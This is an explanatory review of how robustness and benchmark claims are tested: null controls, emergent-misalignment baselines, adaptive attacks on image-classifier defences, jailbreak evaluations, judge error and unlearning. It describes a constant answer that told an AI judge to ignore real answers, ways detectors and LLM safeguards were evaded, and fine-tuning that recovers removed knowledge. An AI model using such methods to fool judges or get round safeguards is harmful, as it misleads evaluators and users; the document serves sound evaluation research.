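The simplest null control for a capability benchmark is an entrant that does nothing useful. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to compare an entrant's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's answers. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes entering a program that gives the same answer to every instruction. The program won 86.5% of comparisons after the benchmark's adjustment for length, while the best verified model won 57.5%.

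The constant-answer test was more of an attack than a null control. Ordinary constant answers, including some that claimed to be good, had win rates below 1%. The winning text imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, told the judge to ignore the real answers, and supplied a fake comparison between two empty ones to exploit the judge's tendency to prefer whichever came first. That version won 76.8%, and adding a prefix found by automated search raised this to 86.5%. The same approach scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, against 82.6 for the best verified model. The attack did not require access to the test instructions. The result shows that a dishonest entrant could win, but it gives little reason to doubt the scores of models that actually answered the questions.

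An agent can pass some tasks in τ-bench by doing nothing. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, and scores them mainly by whether the database ends in the right state. In some tasks the right outcome is no change, for example when a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that stops immediately also passes, unless the task requires particular words in the reply. This idle agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the shop tasks. GPT-4o, the kind of model the benchmark was built to challenge, passed fewer than half of the tasks overall.

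The problem is worse for τ-bench's reliability measure, which counts a task only if the agent passes it in all of several attempts. A real agent's score falls as the number of attempts grows, while the idle agent's stays at 38% because it does the same thing each time.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) used τ-bench and called the database check a rigorous test of whether an agent understood the task and took the right steps. The check can't establish either for tasks that should end with no change to the database, because an agent that does nothing also passes. A benchmark could require evidence that the agent looked up the booking and explained the refusal. Until it does, evaluators can at least report the idle agent's score beside the others.

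### A baseline for emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that a model develops after narrow training. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code then gives malicious advice or praises AI domination in unrelated conversations. A natural null control is to fine-tune a model on harmless data.

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on two datasets. One had 5,000 exchanges expressing unpopular tastes in areas such as art and music. The other had 200 correct, harmless answers that involved excrement, such as facts about manure. They asked each resulting model eight open-ended questions 150 times each, and GPT-4o mini rated every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for agreement with human values. They counted a coherent answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for values. After training on unpopular tastes,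 54 of 918 coherent answers were misaligned (5.88%), compared with 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) after training on the other set.

Gupta and colleagues compared these figures with rates from studies that trained models on harmful data. They also rescored answers from a model that Kaczér and colleagues had trained on a legal dataset.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Excess over the two harmless datasets |
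|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.01% | None |
| Extreme sports | Under 10% | At most 4.1 to 5.5 points |
| Legal dataset | 32.71% | 26.8 to 28.2 points |

The rate for insecure code is no higher than the harmless baseline, so on its own it isn't evidence that harmful content matters. The rate for the legal dataset is well above the baseline. These comparisons are rough because the figures come from different studies and partly from different models. Sampling error alone gives the two baselines ranges of about 4.4% to 7.4% and 3.3% to 5.8%, and the true uncertainty is larger because all the answers come from the same eight questions.

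The judge's settings can change the measured rate by about as much as the smaller effects do. GPT-4o mini often gives a score of exactly 30. Using its single most likely score, the rate for unpopular tastes is 3.72% if 30 counts as acceptable and 9.62% if it counts as misaligned. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, the same answers give 8.02% and 12.87%. Averaging over GPT-4o mini's likely scores removes the problem at the boundary and gives the 5.88% above. An insecure-code rate of 4% could therefore fall above or below the baseline depending on a choice that few readers would notice.

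The legal result holds under these choices. Its rate is 26.87% or 42.00% with GPT-4o mini's single most likely scores, depending on the rule. That is 23 or 32 percentage points above the rate for unpopular tastes under the same rule. Even its lowest rate is 14 points above the highest rate for unpopular tastes.

It is less clear what the baseline measures. Training on odd but harmless data may weaken a model's safeguards, in which case some of the 5% is real misalignment with an unexpected cause. Some may also be false alarms, because the judge is told at the start of its instructions that the model might be harmful and at the end that no harmful case should be missed. A rate for Llama before fine-tuning would help separate these possibilities, but Gupta and colleagues don't give one. To isolate the effect of harmful content, researchers could train the same model on sound legal advice in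 the same format as the harmful set and have one judge score both versions.

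## Attacks designed against the defence: image classifiers

The score behind a claim that a system resists attack depends on the attacker's skill as well as on the system. Researchers have studied this problem most thoroughly with image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI alignment researchers, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a photo of a tabby cat that a classifier labels correctly with 88% confidence. After changes that a person can hardly see, the classifier labels it guacamole with 99% confidence.

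Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences against such changes. Many had good published scores that collapsed under adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

### Robust accuracy and its upper bound

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and may do. In the usual threat model for image classifiers, the attacker knows everything about the classifier and its defence, including the weights, but may change each image only a little. A norm measures the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels changed. Many tests use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 (about 0.031), which means each pixel value can move up or down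 by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Let ℓ be a loss that is high when the classifier f does badly on an image x with the correct label y. The worst-case loss within a radius ε is

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

where δ is the change to the image. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes.

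Computing this worst case exactly is infeasible for most practical networks, so researchers search for harmful changes instead. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at or near the original image and calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss. It takes a small step in that direction, pulls the image back if it has gone past the limit, and repeats the process tens or thousands of times.

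If the search finds a change that fools the classifier, the classifier is not robust on that image, but a failed search may have missed such a change. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower that bound. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on half the test images and a second attack fools it on the other half. Accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but robust accuracy is zero.

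### Ten detectors

Some researchers tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how it works but doesn't have its parameters.

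Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than believed even against the attacker who didn't know about them. One detector caught 99% of adversarial examples from two simple attacks. Against a stronger published attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of normal images. They recommended that researchers report, at a minimum, the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

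The attacker with full knowledge could evade all ten detectors. For several of them, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into a single function with an extra class for "adversarial", then ran an ordinary attack on that function. One detector had caught 98.5% of attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, when the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker who knew about the detector succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger on average than those needed against an undefended classifier.

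Another detector relied on a shortcut in MNIST. The pixels around the edge of a normal digit image are nearly always exactly zero, and typical attacks change them, so adversarial examples looked statistically unusual. On CIFAR-10, the same test found no difference between normal and adversarial images.

The hardest detector to beat ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged images on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They found that their loss function was hard to optimise, replaced it, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, their adaptive evaluation would have seemed to support the defence.

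They considered this detector the only one they had not completely broken. It forced the attacker to make changes to CIFAR-10 images that were about five times as large, though still too small to see. They had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors themselves because the original code was unavailable, so some of the weaknesses against simpler attacks could have come from the rebuilt versions.

### Obfuscated gradients

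*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed that their defences withstood an attacker with full knowledge, but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning their design kept the gradient from leading an attacker to adversarial examples. This can make an attack fail without reducing the number of adversarial examples that exist, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out.

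| Type of obfuscated gradient | Why the attack fails | Way round it | Example | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step such as rounding has no useful gradient | Run the step as normal, but take the gradient of a smooth approximation | Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% → 0% |
| Stochastic | Random changes to the image or network make each gradient unreliable | Average the gradient over many random draws | Random resizing and padding | 32.8% → 0% |
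| Vanishing or exploding | A long chain of calculations makes the gradient far too small or too large | Approximate the chain, or search over a different variable | PixelDefend, which moves an image towards more typical ones before classifying it | 46% → 9% |

Athalye and colleagues count six of the seven defences as completely circumvented and one, Defense-GAN, as partly circumvented. Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy on MNIST under their best attack. They argue that this remaining accuracy came only from imperfections in the method and that its underlying principle gives no protection. Another of the seven was a detection method whose authors said they had not intended it as a defence.

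The paper on random resizing had called an attack that accounted for more of the random choices "computationally impossible", but averaging the gradient over those choices reduced accuracy to zero.

### Signs of a faulty attack

Athalye and colleagues also list results that should make a reader suspect that the attack is flawed. One is a single-step attack that beats an iterative one. An iterative attack recalculates the gradient after each small step, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, its search has probably got stuck.

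A black-box attack, which doesn't use the classifier's internal details, should never beat the best white-box attack, which can use them. An attacker with full access could also run the black-box attack. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy against its white-box attack for a classifier that combined the encoding with training on adversarial examples. A black-box attack using adversarial images made for a different classifier lowered accuracy to 67%, so the white-box attack was missing many adversarial images.

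An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else. Accuracy should also reach chance well before the limit disappears. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines a defence for which an earlier paper had reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes of that size can turn every image the same grey, and no classifier can then be right more than about 10% of the time. The earlier paper presented the steep fall in accuracy as evidence that the defence was genuine, even though accuracy was still far too high.

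Two other signs are that random guessing finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none, and that allowing larger changes to the image doesn't make the attack more successful.

A particularly simple case in Carlini's talk is a defence published at IEEE S&P, a top computer security conference. The classifier had 92% accuracy on normal images. When Carlini ran the authors' attack code on some of the test images, accuracy rose to 100%. An attack that does nothing would have left accuracy unchanged, so this one was moving images towards the correct label. Carlini changed one character to make the code move images in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. The authors had noticed the rise and offered an explanation for it in their paper.

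### Thirteen defences with better tests

By 2020, researchers proposing new defences routinely tested them with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences from leading conferences and found ways round all of them. They say that nearly all the papers had included an adaptive evaluation, though in their notes on the individual defences they identify three that had not. The teams behind twelve of the thirteen defences confirmed the new results.

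These are some of the results on CIFAR-10. The limit is about 8/255 except for ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01.

| Defence | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
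| Asymmetrical adversarial training, with a separate classifier | 30% | 11% |

Where accuracy stayed well above zero, a defence's new idea wasn't necessarily responsible. The classifier used with mixup inference had 42.5% robust accuracy without it. ME-Net had 32%, while the same type of network reached over 40% with adversarial training alone.

The first improvements to the attack on the ensemble diversity defence required no new technique. The original paper had run PGD for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 50 steps brought it to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and three attempts per image to 7%. The researchers then switched to an attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original. This brought accuracy to 5%, and repeating it brought accuracy to zero. Each figure was a valid upper bound on robustness, but all except the last were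 poor estimates of it.

Asymmetrical adversarial training seemed much more solid, and Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to withstand their attacks. In the version in the table, a classifier chooses a class and a separate detector for that class decides whether to reject the image. An attacker needs to fool only the detector for the chosen class. The original adaptive attack also targeted the other detectors unnecessarily, so the team picked one wrong class at a time and attacked only its detector. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of normal images.

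These results show that the label "adaptive" is weak evidence of an attack's quality. Some authors had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence, and others had combined so many goals in one loss function that the search could not satisfy them all. Tramèr and colleagues chose examples that illustrated different ideas, so their results don't give a failure rate for defences in general. They also say that the defences' techniques may have some merit. ME-Net's classifier, for example, was moderately robust even without the processing step that was supposed to protect it.

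### Automating the attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand, because anyone can build a weak defence that blocks a given attack. Automated attacks have nevertheless made published robustness figures more reliable. AutoAttack, released in 2020, runs four different attacks that the user doesn't have to tune. It lowered almost all the robustness figures that earlier papers had reported, according to *RobustBench* (2020), which introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack.

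The RobustBench leaderboard accepts only classifiers that AutoAttack can test properly. They must generally have nonzero gradients, give the same output every time, and not run an optimisation on each image. The organisers say that defences which break these rules, apart from those with provable guarantees, often just make gradient-based attacks harder without being much more robust. The organisers also welcome adaptive attacks from outsiders, since researchers could otherwise design defences that happen to beat AutoAttack.

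AutoAttack had also been run on four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, and it only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) narrowed this gap with a program that searches for a suitable attack on each defence. The program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences, and did about as well or better on the rest. Some of the work of tailoring an attack to a defence can therefore be automated, though the program can only find attacks that can be built from the components it is given.

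Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automated the search for signs of a faulty attack. Their six indicators check whether:

- the gradient is missing or zero
- the loss jumps when the image changes very slightly
- the attack finds an adversarial example but returns a different image
- the loss is still falling when the attack stops
- an attack fools a simplified copy of the classifier but not the real one
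- an attack with no size limit fails

The third problem was a bug in four widely used software libraries. Their versions of PGD returned the last image the search reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier.

Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven defences, using 100 test images for each. At least one indicator flagged every original evaluation, and fixing the problems cut accuracy from between 32% and 95% to between 0% and 9%. The 9% was for k-Winners Take All. Two indicators still flagged the repaired attack on that defence, correctly, since Tramèr and colleagues had reduced its accuracy to almost zero with a better attack. To check for false alarms, the team also tested an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one. No indicator flagged either, and the adversarially trained classifier kept 48% accuracy.

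They then examined six newer models that had seemed robust, and declared all six evaluations unreliable because attacks with no size limit sometimes failed. For one model, with an apparent robust accuracy of 90%, the unlimited attack failed on all ten images they tried, which is a strong reason to distrust the 90%. For the other five, it failed on two to five images out of ten. These failures show that the attacks were imperfect, but not how much a better attack would lower the scores.

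Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that the absence of a warning doesn't prove robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that its automated check caught 11 of 12 known cases of misleading gradients. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

### Defences that held up

One of the two ICLR 2018 defences without obfuscated gradients was adversarial training as developed by Madry and colleagues. Ordinary training chooses the network's weights to minimise its average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average worst-case loss:

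$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

where θ stands for the weights. At each step of training, an attack such as PGD looks for a harmful change to each image, and the network then learns to classify the changed image correctly. Athalye and colleagues' attacks left 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which did not contradict the original claims. The other survivor was a variant that had claimed much less. It had about 15% accuracy at a limit of 0.015, where Madry and colleagues' method had over 70%.

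The protection from adversarial training depends on the attack used in training. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had only 30% accuracy under Athalye and colleagues' attack, lower than adversarial training without the encoding. The network had learned to resist the weak attack used in its training, which gave it much less protection against the stronger one. Athalye and colleagues also note that training against ℓ∞ changes gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

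Certified defences avoid the problem of weak attacks by proving that no permitted change to a given image can alter its predicted label. The share of images that are correctly labelled and have such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and the accuracy under the best attack is an upper bound. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, say that the gap between these bounds is large, and that most certification methods either fail to scale to large datasets or need much more computation.

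A proof of robustness covers only the changes it assumes. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a "Shadow Attack" that breaks certified defences, which rely on such proofs. If the proof is valid, an attack can succeed only by going outside its limits, for example with a change that is large by the chosen norm but hard for a person to see.

Robust accuracy has improved slowly on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. *Auto-ART* used a March 2026 copy, which lists a 2020 model with 65.87% robust accuracy and 91.10% accuracy on normal images. An older copy of the table on Carlini's website, *Initial Query*, has a 2023 model in first place with 71.07% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that a larger network from Bartoldson and colleagues was first by June 2026. The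 table may not include the newest work, since the 98 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from it all date from 2018 to 2024.

Results from smaller networks are closer to those of 2018. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) includes two training methods published in 2025 and 2026 in its comparison. With a medium-sized network, these methods reach about 48% to 51% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks compared. Carlini says progress on this benchmark levelled off after 2020, despite more than nine thousand papers on adversarial examples in ten years.

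### Whether the threat model is realistic

A common objection is that real attackers seldom have full access to a classifier. Carlini accepts that the field may have chosen too hard a problem, and says that nobody will really make a classifier mistake cats for guacamole. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) raises the possibility that a defence that fails against a fully informed attacker could still help against a weaker one.

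This does not justify the claims tested in the three debunking papers. Tramèr and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues kept to the threat model that each defence's authors had chosen, which included attackers with full knowledge of the defence. Attackers also sometimes need much less knowledge. For one of the ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of the defended classifier on separate data and attacked the copy. The resulting images fooled the real classifier 98% of the time, and the changes to them were only 4% larger than those needed when neither classifier had the defence.

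Athalye and colleagues argue that a realistic threat model should at least assume that the attacker knows the classifier's design and training method and can send it images. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing time, because a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one has not made the classifier more robust. That is true of robust accuracy as they define it, but a large enough increase in computing time could still deter some real attackers.

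The threat model can also be too weak. Real attackers don't have to keep their changes within a norm bound, and Schwinn and colleagues call such limits "tractable but incomplete". A high score against attacks within those limits therefore doesn't establish that a classifier is secure in use.

Carlini defends worst-case tests by arguing that if a determined attacker can't make a system fail, chance won't either. But a successful attack may have found a failure that would almost never occur by accident. The main advantage of the narrow threat model is that other researchers can check claims about it. Carlini says two days are enough to test a new image defence, but doubts anyone knows how to do the same for a language model's defences.

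## Robustness claims for language-model safeguards and unlearning

Language-model safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests and, often, separate classifiers that screen requests and replies. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) re-tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

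The pattern from image classifiers has thus repeated for published language-model defences. Earlier that year, Schwinn and colleagues had predicted that outsiders would rarely re-test these defences, because attacks on language models need so much computing and manual work. One large re-test doesn't disprove that prediction.

### What makes language models harder to test

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that robustness is harder to define, achieve and measure in language models than in image classifiers. The main differences, as of 2025, were these:

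| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a successful attack | The classifier gives the wrong label | The reply is harmful, with no agreed definition of harm |
| What the attacker may change | Pixel values, within a small limit | Usually any text at all |
| How researchers search for attacks | By following gradients | Text is discrete, so gradients help much less, and people often beat automated searches |
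| Who scores the result | A program compares two labels | Usually another language model, called a judge |
| Shared standard | AutoAttack and RobustBench | No standard attack, and settings that vary between papers |

One of the best checks on an image defence is whether an attack succeeds when it can change the image by any amount. This check doesn't work for language models, because attacks on them already have no such limit, and Schwinn and colleagues point out that automated attacks often fail even against models with no added defence. A low success rate could therefore mean that the model is robust or that the attack searched poorly.

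The lack of an agreed definition also affects scores. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a safety failure, although not every developer trains its models to avoid it. A model can then look easy to attack when it is only doing what its developer allows.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that an earlier study had used to compare jailbreaks. One request asks how subscriptions to adult websites work. The researchers judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied, while seven were borderline and two were fine. The earlier study had reported that models complied with between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests without any attack, but some of that compliance was harmless.

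### Small samples and unreported settings

Even with well-chosen requests, many tests are too small to tell defences apart. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, a position paper at ICML 2026, note that most sets of harmful requests contain 100 to 500 items and that some papers use only 40 or 50. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Two defences tested on separate samples of that size would have to differ by about 11 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Testing both on the same requests usually helps, but it doesn't make the requests more representative of what real users send.

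Beyer and colleagues also ran one attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under several reasonable settings, varying details such as the template that formats the conversation and the numerical precision of the model's weights. The attack succeeded 71% to 85% of the time, but only 47% of the time when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. A new defence that appeared to cut the success rate from 85% to 71% might therefore have done nothing, if its developers used a different template or precision from the paper they compared it with.

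Most tests cover only the reply produced by taking the model's most likely word at each step. Deployed chatbots choose at random among likely words, so they sometimes give replies that these tests miss. Beyer and colleagues recommend sampling several replies under realistic settings and judging each one.

They also want every defence tested on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon to make it pop. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score, yet many papers on defences report only general ability tests, which may not reveal that a model refuses harmless requests.

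Small tests are still useful. Beyer and colleagues concede that attacks can take hundreds of thousands of model runs per request, and that a small sample can show a large effect. Fifty requests would be plenty to distinguish an attack success rate near zero from one above 90%, the change for most defences in the re-test by Nasr and colleagues, but too few to rank two defences a few percentage points apart.

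### How judge errors change the score

The judge adds another source of error, which a larger sample doesn't remove. Suppose a share α of a model's replies are truly harmful, and TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates. Chouldechova and colleagues give the success rate that a test will report on average:

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

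In their example, half of the replies from each of two systems are harmful, and the judge classifies 80% of the replies from each correctly. Yet the measured rate of harmful replies is 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless replies from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second. To compare two systems or two attacks, researchers need the judge's error rates on harmful and harmless replies for each of them.

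Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 replies. HarmBench's purpose-built classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful (its precision). Three small general-purpose models prompted to act as judges caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful replies, though Gao didn't tune the prompts.

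Gao suggests correcting a reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, but precision depends on how common harmful replies are. About 45% of the replies in Gao's sample were harmful, and the published figures imply that the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. If only 5% of replies were harmful and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, the reported success rate would be about 20%. Multiplying by 83.5%, the precision in Gao's sample, would lower it only to about 17%. Only about a quarter of the flagged replies would be harmful, so the correct multiplier would be much smaller.

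Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) reported much less favourable results for judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They collected human labels for 6,642 replies that four open models had given to plain harmful requests and to several kinds of attack. They then tested four judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would score 50%, and the judges did little better than that. The HarmBench classifier scored 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests and 58% on those of a larger Gemma model. Another judge, JailJudge, had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's replies, depending on the attack, so moving its threshold would not have helped much.

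The researchers blame distribution shift, because developers validate judges on ordinary replies, while attacks can produce distorted text and each model has its own style. The variation between attacks and models supports this explanation, but the way the team chose replies for labelling also lowered the scores. A fifth judge, StrongREJECT, screened all the replies, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would call every remaining reply harmful and score 50% on the balanced subset, however accurate it was on replies in general. The near-chance results therefore apply only to replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, and they don't contradict the 90% overall accuracy that Gao found for the HarmBench classifier.

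The selection doesn't make reported attack success rates reliable, because those rates count flagged replies. People rated only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 flagged replies as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) The calculation from Gao's figures shows that precision can be this low simply because harmful replies are rare, so the 22% alone doesn't prove distribution shift. Whatever the cause, a researcher who relied only on StrongREJECT would have greatly overestimated how often these attacks worked.

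Using several judges only partly solves the problem. For some kinds of request in the audit, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. Rando and colleagues warn that a defence with a filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly because it blocks the replies the judge would have flagged, while letting through harmful ones that both miss.

### Attacks need baselines too

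A judge's false alarms inflate the measured success rate most for attacks that make many attempts, because researchers usually count a request as a success if the judge flags any one of the replies. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time. With 50 attempts per request, the measured success rate would be about 39% even if the model never gave a harmful reply. Researchers could measure how much of a reported rate comes from the judge's errors by running the whole procedure on replies known to be harmless, as a null control.

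In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for precision. The researchers suggest collecting several flagged replies to each request instead of stopping at the first. Beyer and colleagues recommend that people check about 100 replies for each new attack or defence, which is manageable.

The number of attempts affects the measured success rate even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier paper that reported 89% success for its own method, which got 392 replies per request, and 31% for a rival, which got one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%. The comparison therefore can't show which method is better.

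The baseline was to give Llama 2 7B the same 160 requests unaltered, with up to 50 attempts at each. It was scored as successful on 83% of them. The best published method in the earlier study had scored 88% with about as many attempts, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point lead means little. Some of the requests were harmless, so 83% overstates the harm, but that applies equally to the published methods. If an attack doesn't clearly beat unaltered requests given the same number of attempts, its results don't show that its technique adds anything.

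For defences, the equivalent baseline is the same model without the defence. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports 30 of these comparisons across six defences. In 11 of them, attacks succeeded more often on the defended model. The paper concludes that defences sometimes make models less safe, but the count alone is weak evidence of this, because about half of the comparisons would come out worse by chance if the defences had no effect. Eleven out of 30 is close enough to half that the count is also weak evidence that the defences help.

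*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined defences, is a useful model for reporting. Every figure comes from an attacker who knew the defence, and the paper identifies the one defence for which its authors could not build an adaptive attack within their budget. Readers then know that this defence faced an easier test and do not mistake its result for greater robustness.

### Simpler objectives

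Schwinn and colleagues propose testing narrower things to avoid some of these problems. One example is whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Another is a model trained to reveal a secret key only when it receives an input chosen in advance. The researchers know that a successful input exists, so if an attack finds nothing, they know the attack missed it. This restores something like the unlimited-attack check for image classifiers, and it doesn't need a judge.

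They would also score different harms separately and encourage research on open models, whose versions don't change without notice. For commercial models, they suggest that developers guarantee researchers access to fixed versions for a set period.

Schwinn and colleagues discuss the objection that real attackers face whole systems with filters and monitoring, and can look for weaknesses that a simplified test leaves out. Rando and colleagues suggest that each paper should say whether it aims to reveal a security problem or to show that a defensive method is an advance. One clearly harmful result may be enough to reveal a security problem, even without a precise definition of harm. Showing an advance requires a problem defined well enough for others to measure the improvement.

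### Suppressed and removed knowledge

A safeguard can also aim to leave a model without dangerous knowledge, so that a jailbreak has nothing to extract. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. The original, strict definition of unlearning required the model to be indistinguishable from one that had never trained on the data in question. But Rando and colleagues point out that a topic such as biological weapons has no clear list of data to remove, and that much of the relevant knowledge overlaps with ordinary biology.

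Knowledge is suppressed if a model doesn't show it in normal use but still holds it in some form in its weights, and removed if the weights no longer hold it. In 2024, several groups found that they could recover knowledge that unlearning had apparently removed. O'Brien and colleagues say that at most a few hundred steps of further training could consistently undo the existing safeguards.

A claim of suppression needs evidence that the model fails to produce the knowledge under the conditions the claim covers, including any attacks in its threat model. The test also needs controls for damage to the model's general abilities and for the effects of question format and answer cues on WMDP scores. Suppression may be enough for a model available only through a developer's service if it survives the attacks users can make.

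A claim of removal needs a further comparison, because a model's failure to answer doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Following the strict definition of unlearning, researchers can use a similar model trained from the start without the material as a control. If both models receive the same further training and the unlearned one regains the knowledge much faster, something useful probably remained in its weights. Without this control, researchers can't tell whether the further training recovered the knowledge or taught it for the first time. If both models learn at the same speed, that result applies only to the kinds of further training tested.

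The strongest results come from filtering the material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, making them more than ten times as resistant as the post-training methods in the comparison. Filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

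These models never learned most of the harmful knowledge, so it doesn't have to be suppressed. But O'Brien and colleagues also found that the models could use such information when a prompt supplied it. A different method, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped prevent this. None of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied information. The result supports a claim about what the weights contain, but it doesn't show that the model can't help someone who already has the right documents.

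Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to improve on filtering. They removed medical documents from the training text, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. At regular intervals during training, they also adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text each model needed in further training before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for their largest models, with about 1 billion parameters:

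| Method | Medical text needed (million tokens) | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Removing whole documents | 0.10 | 1.0 times |
| Removing documents, then unlearning after training | 0.15 | 1.5 times |
| Removing individual medical words | 0.23 | 2.2 times |
| Removing documents and suppressing during training | 2.09 | 20.4 times |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, starting from about 3 times for the smallest model. The largest model's ability to predict general text hardly changed. An attacker would still need very little computing to overcome the barrier, because two million tokens is about 0.01% of the text used to train the largest model.

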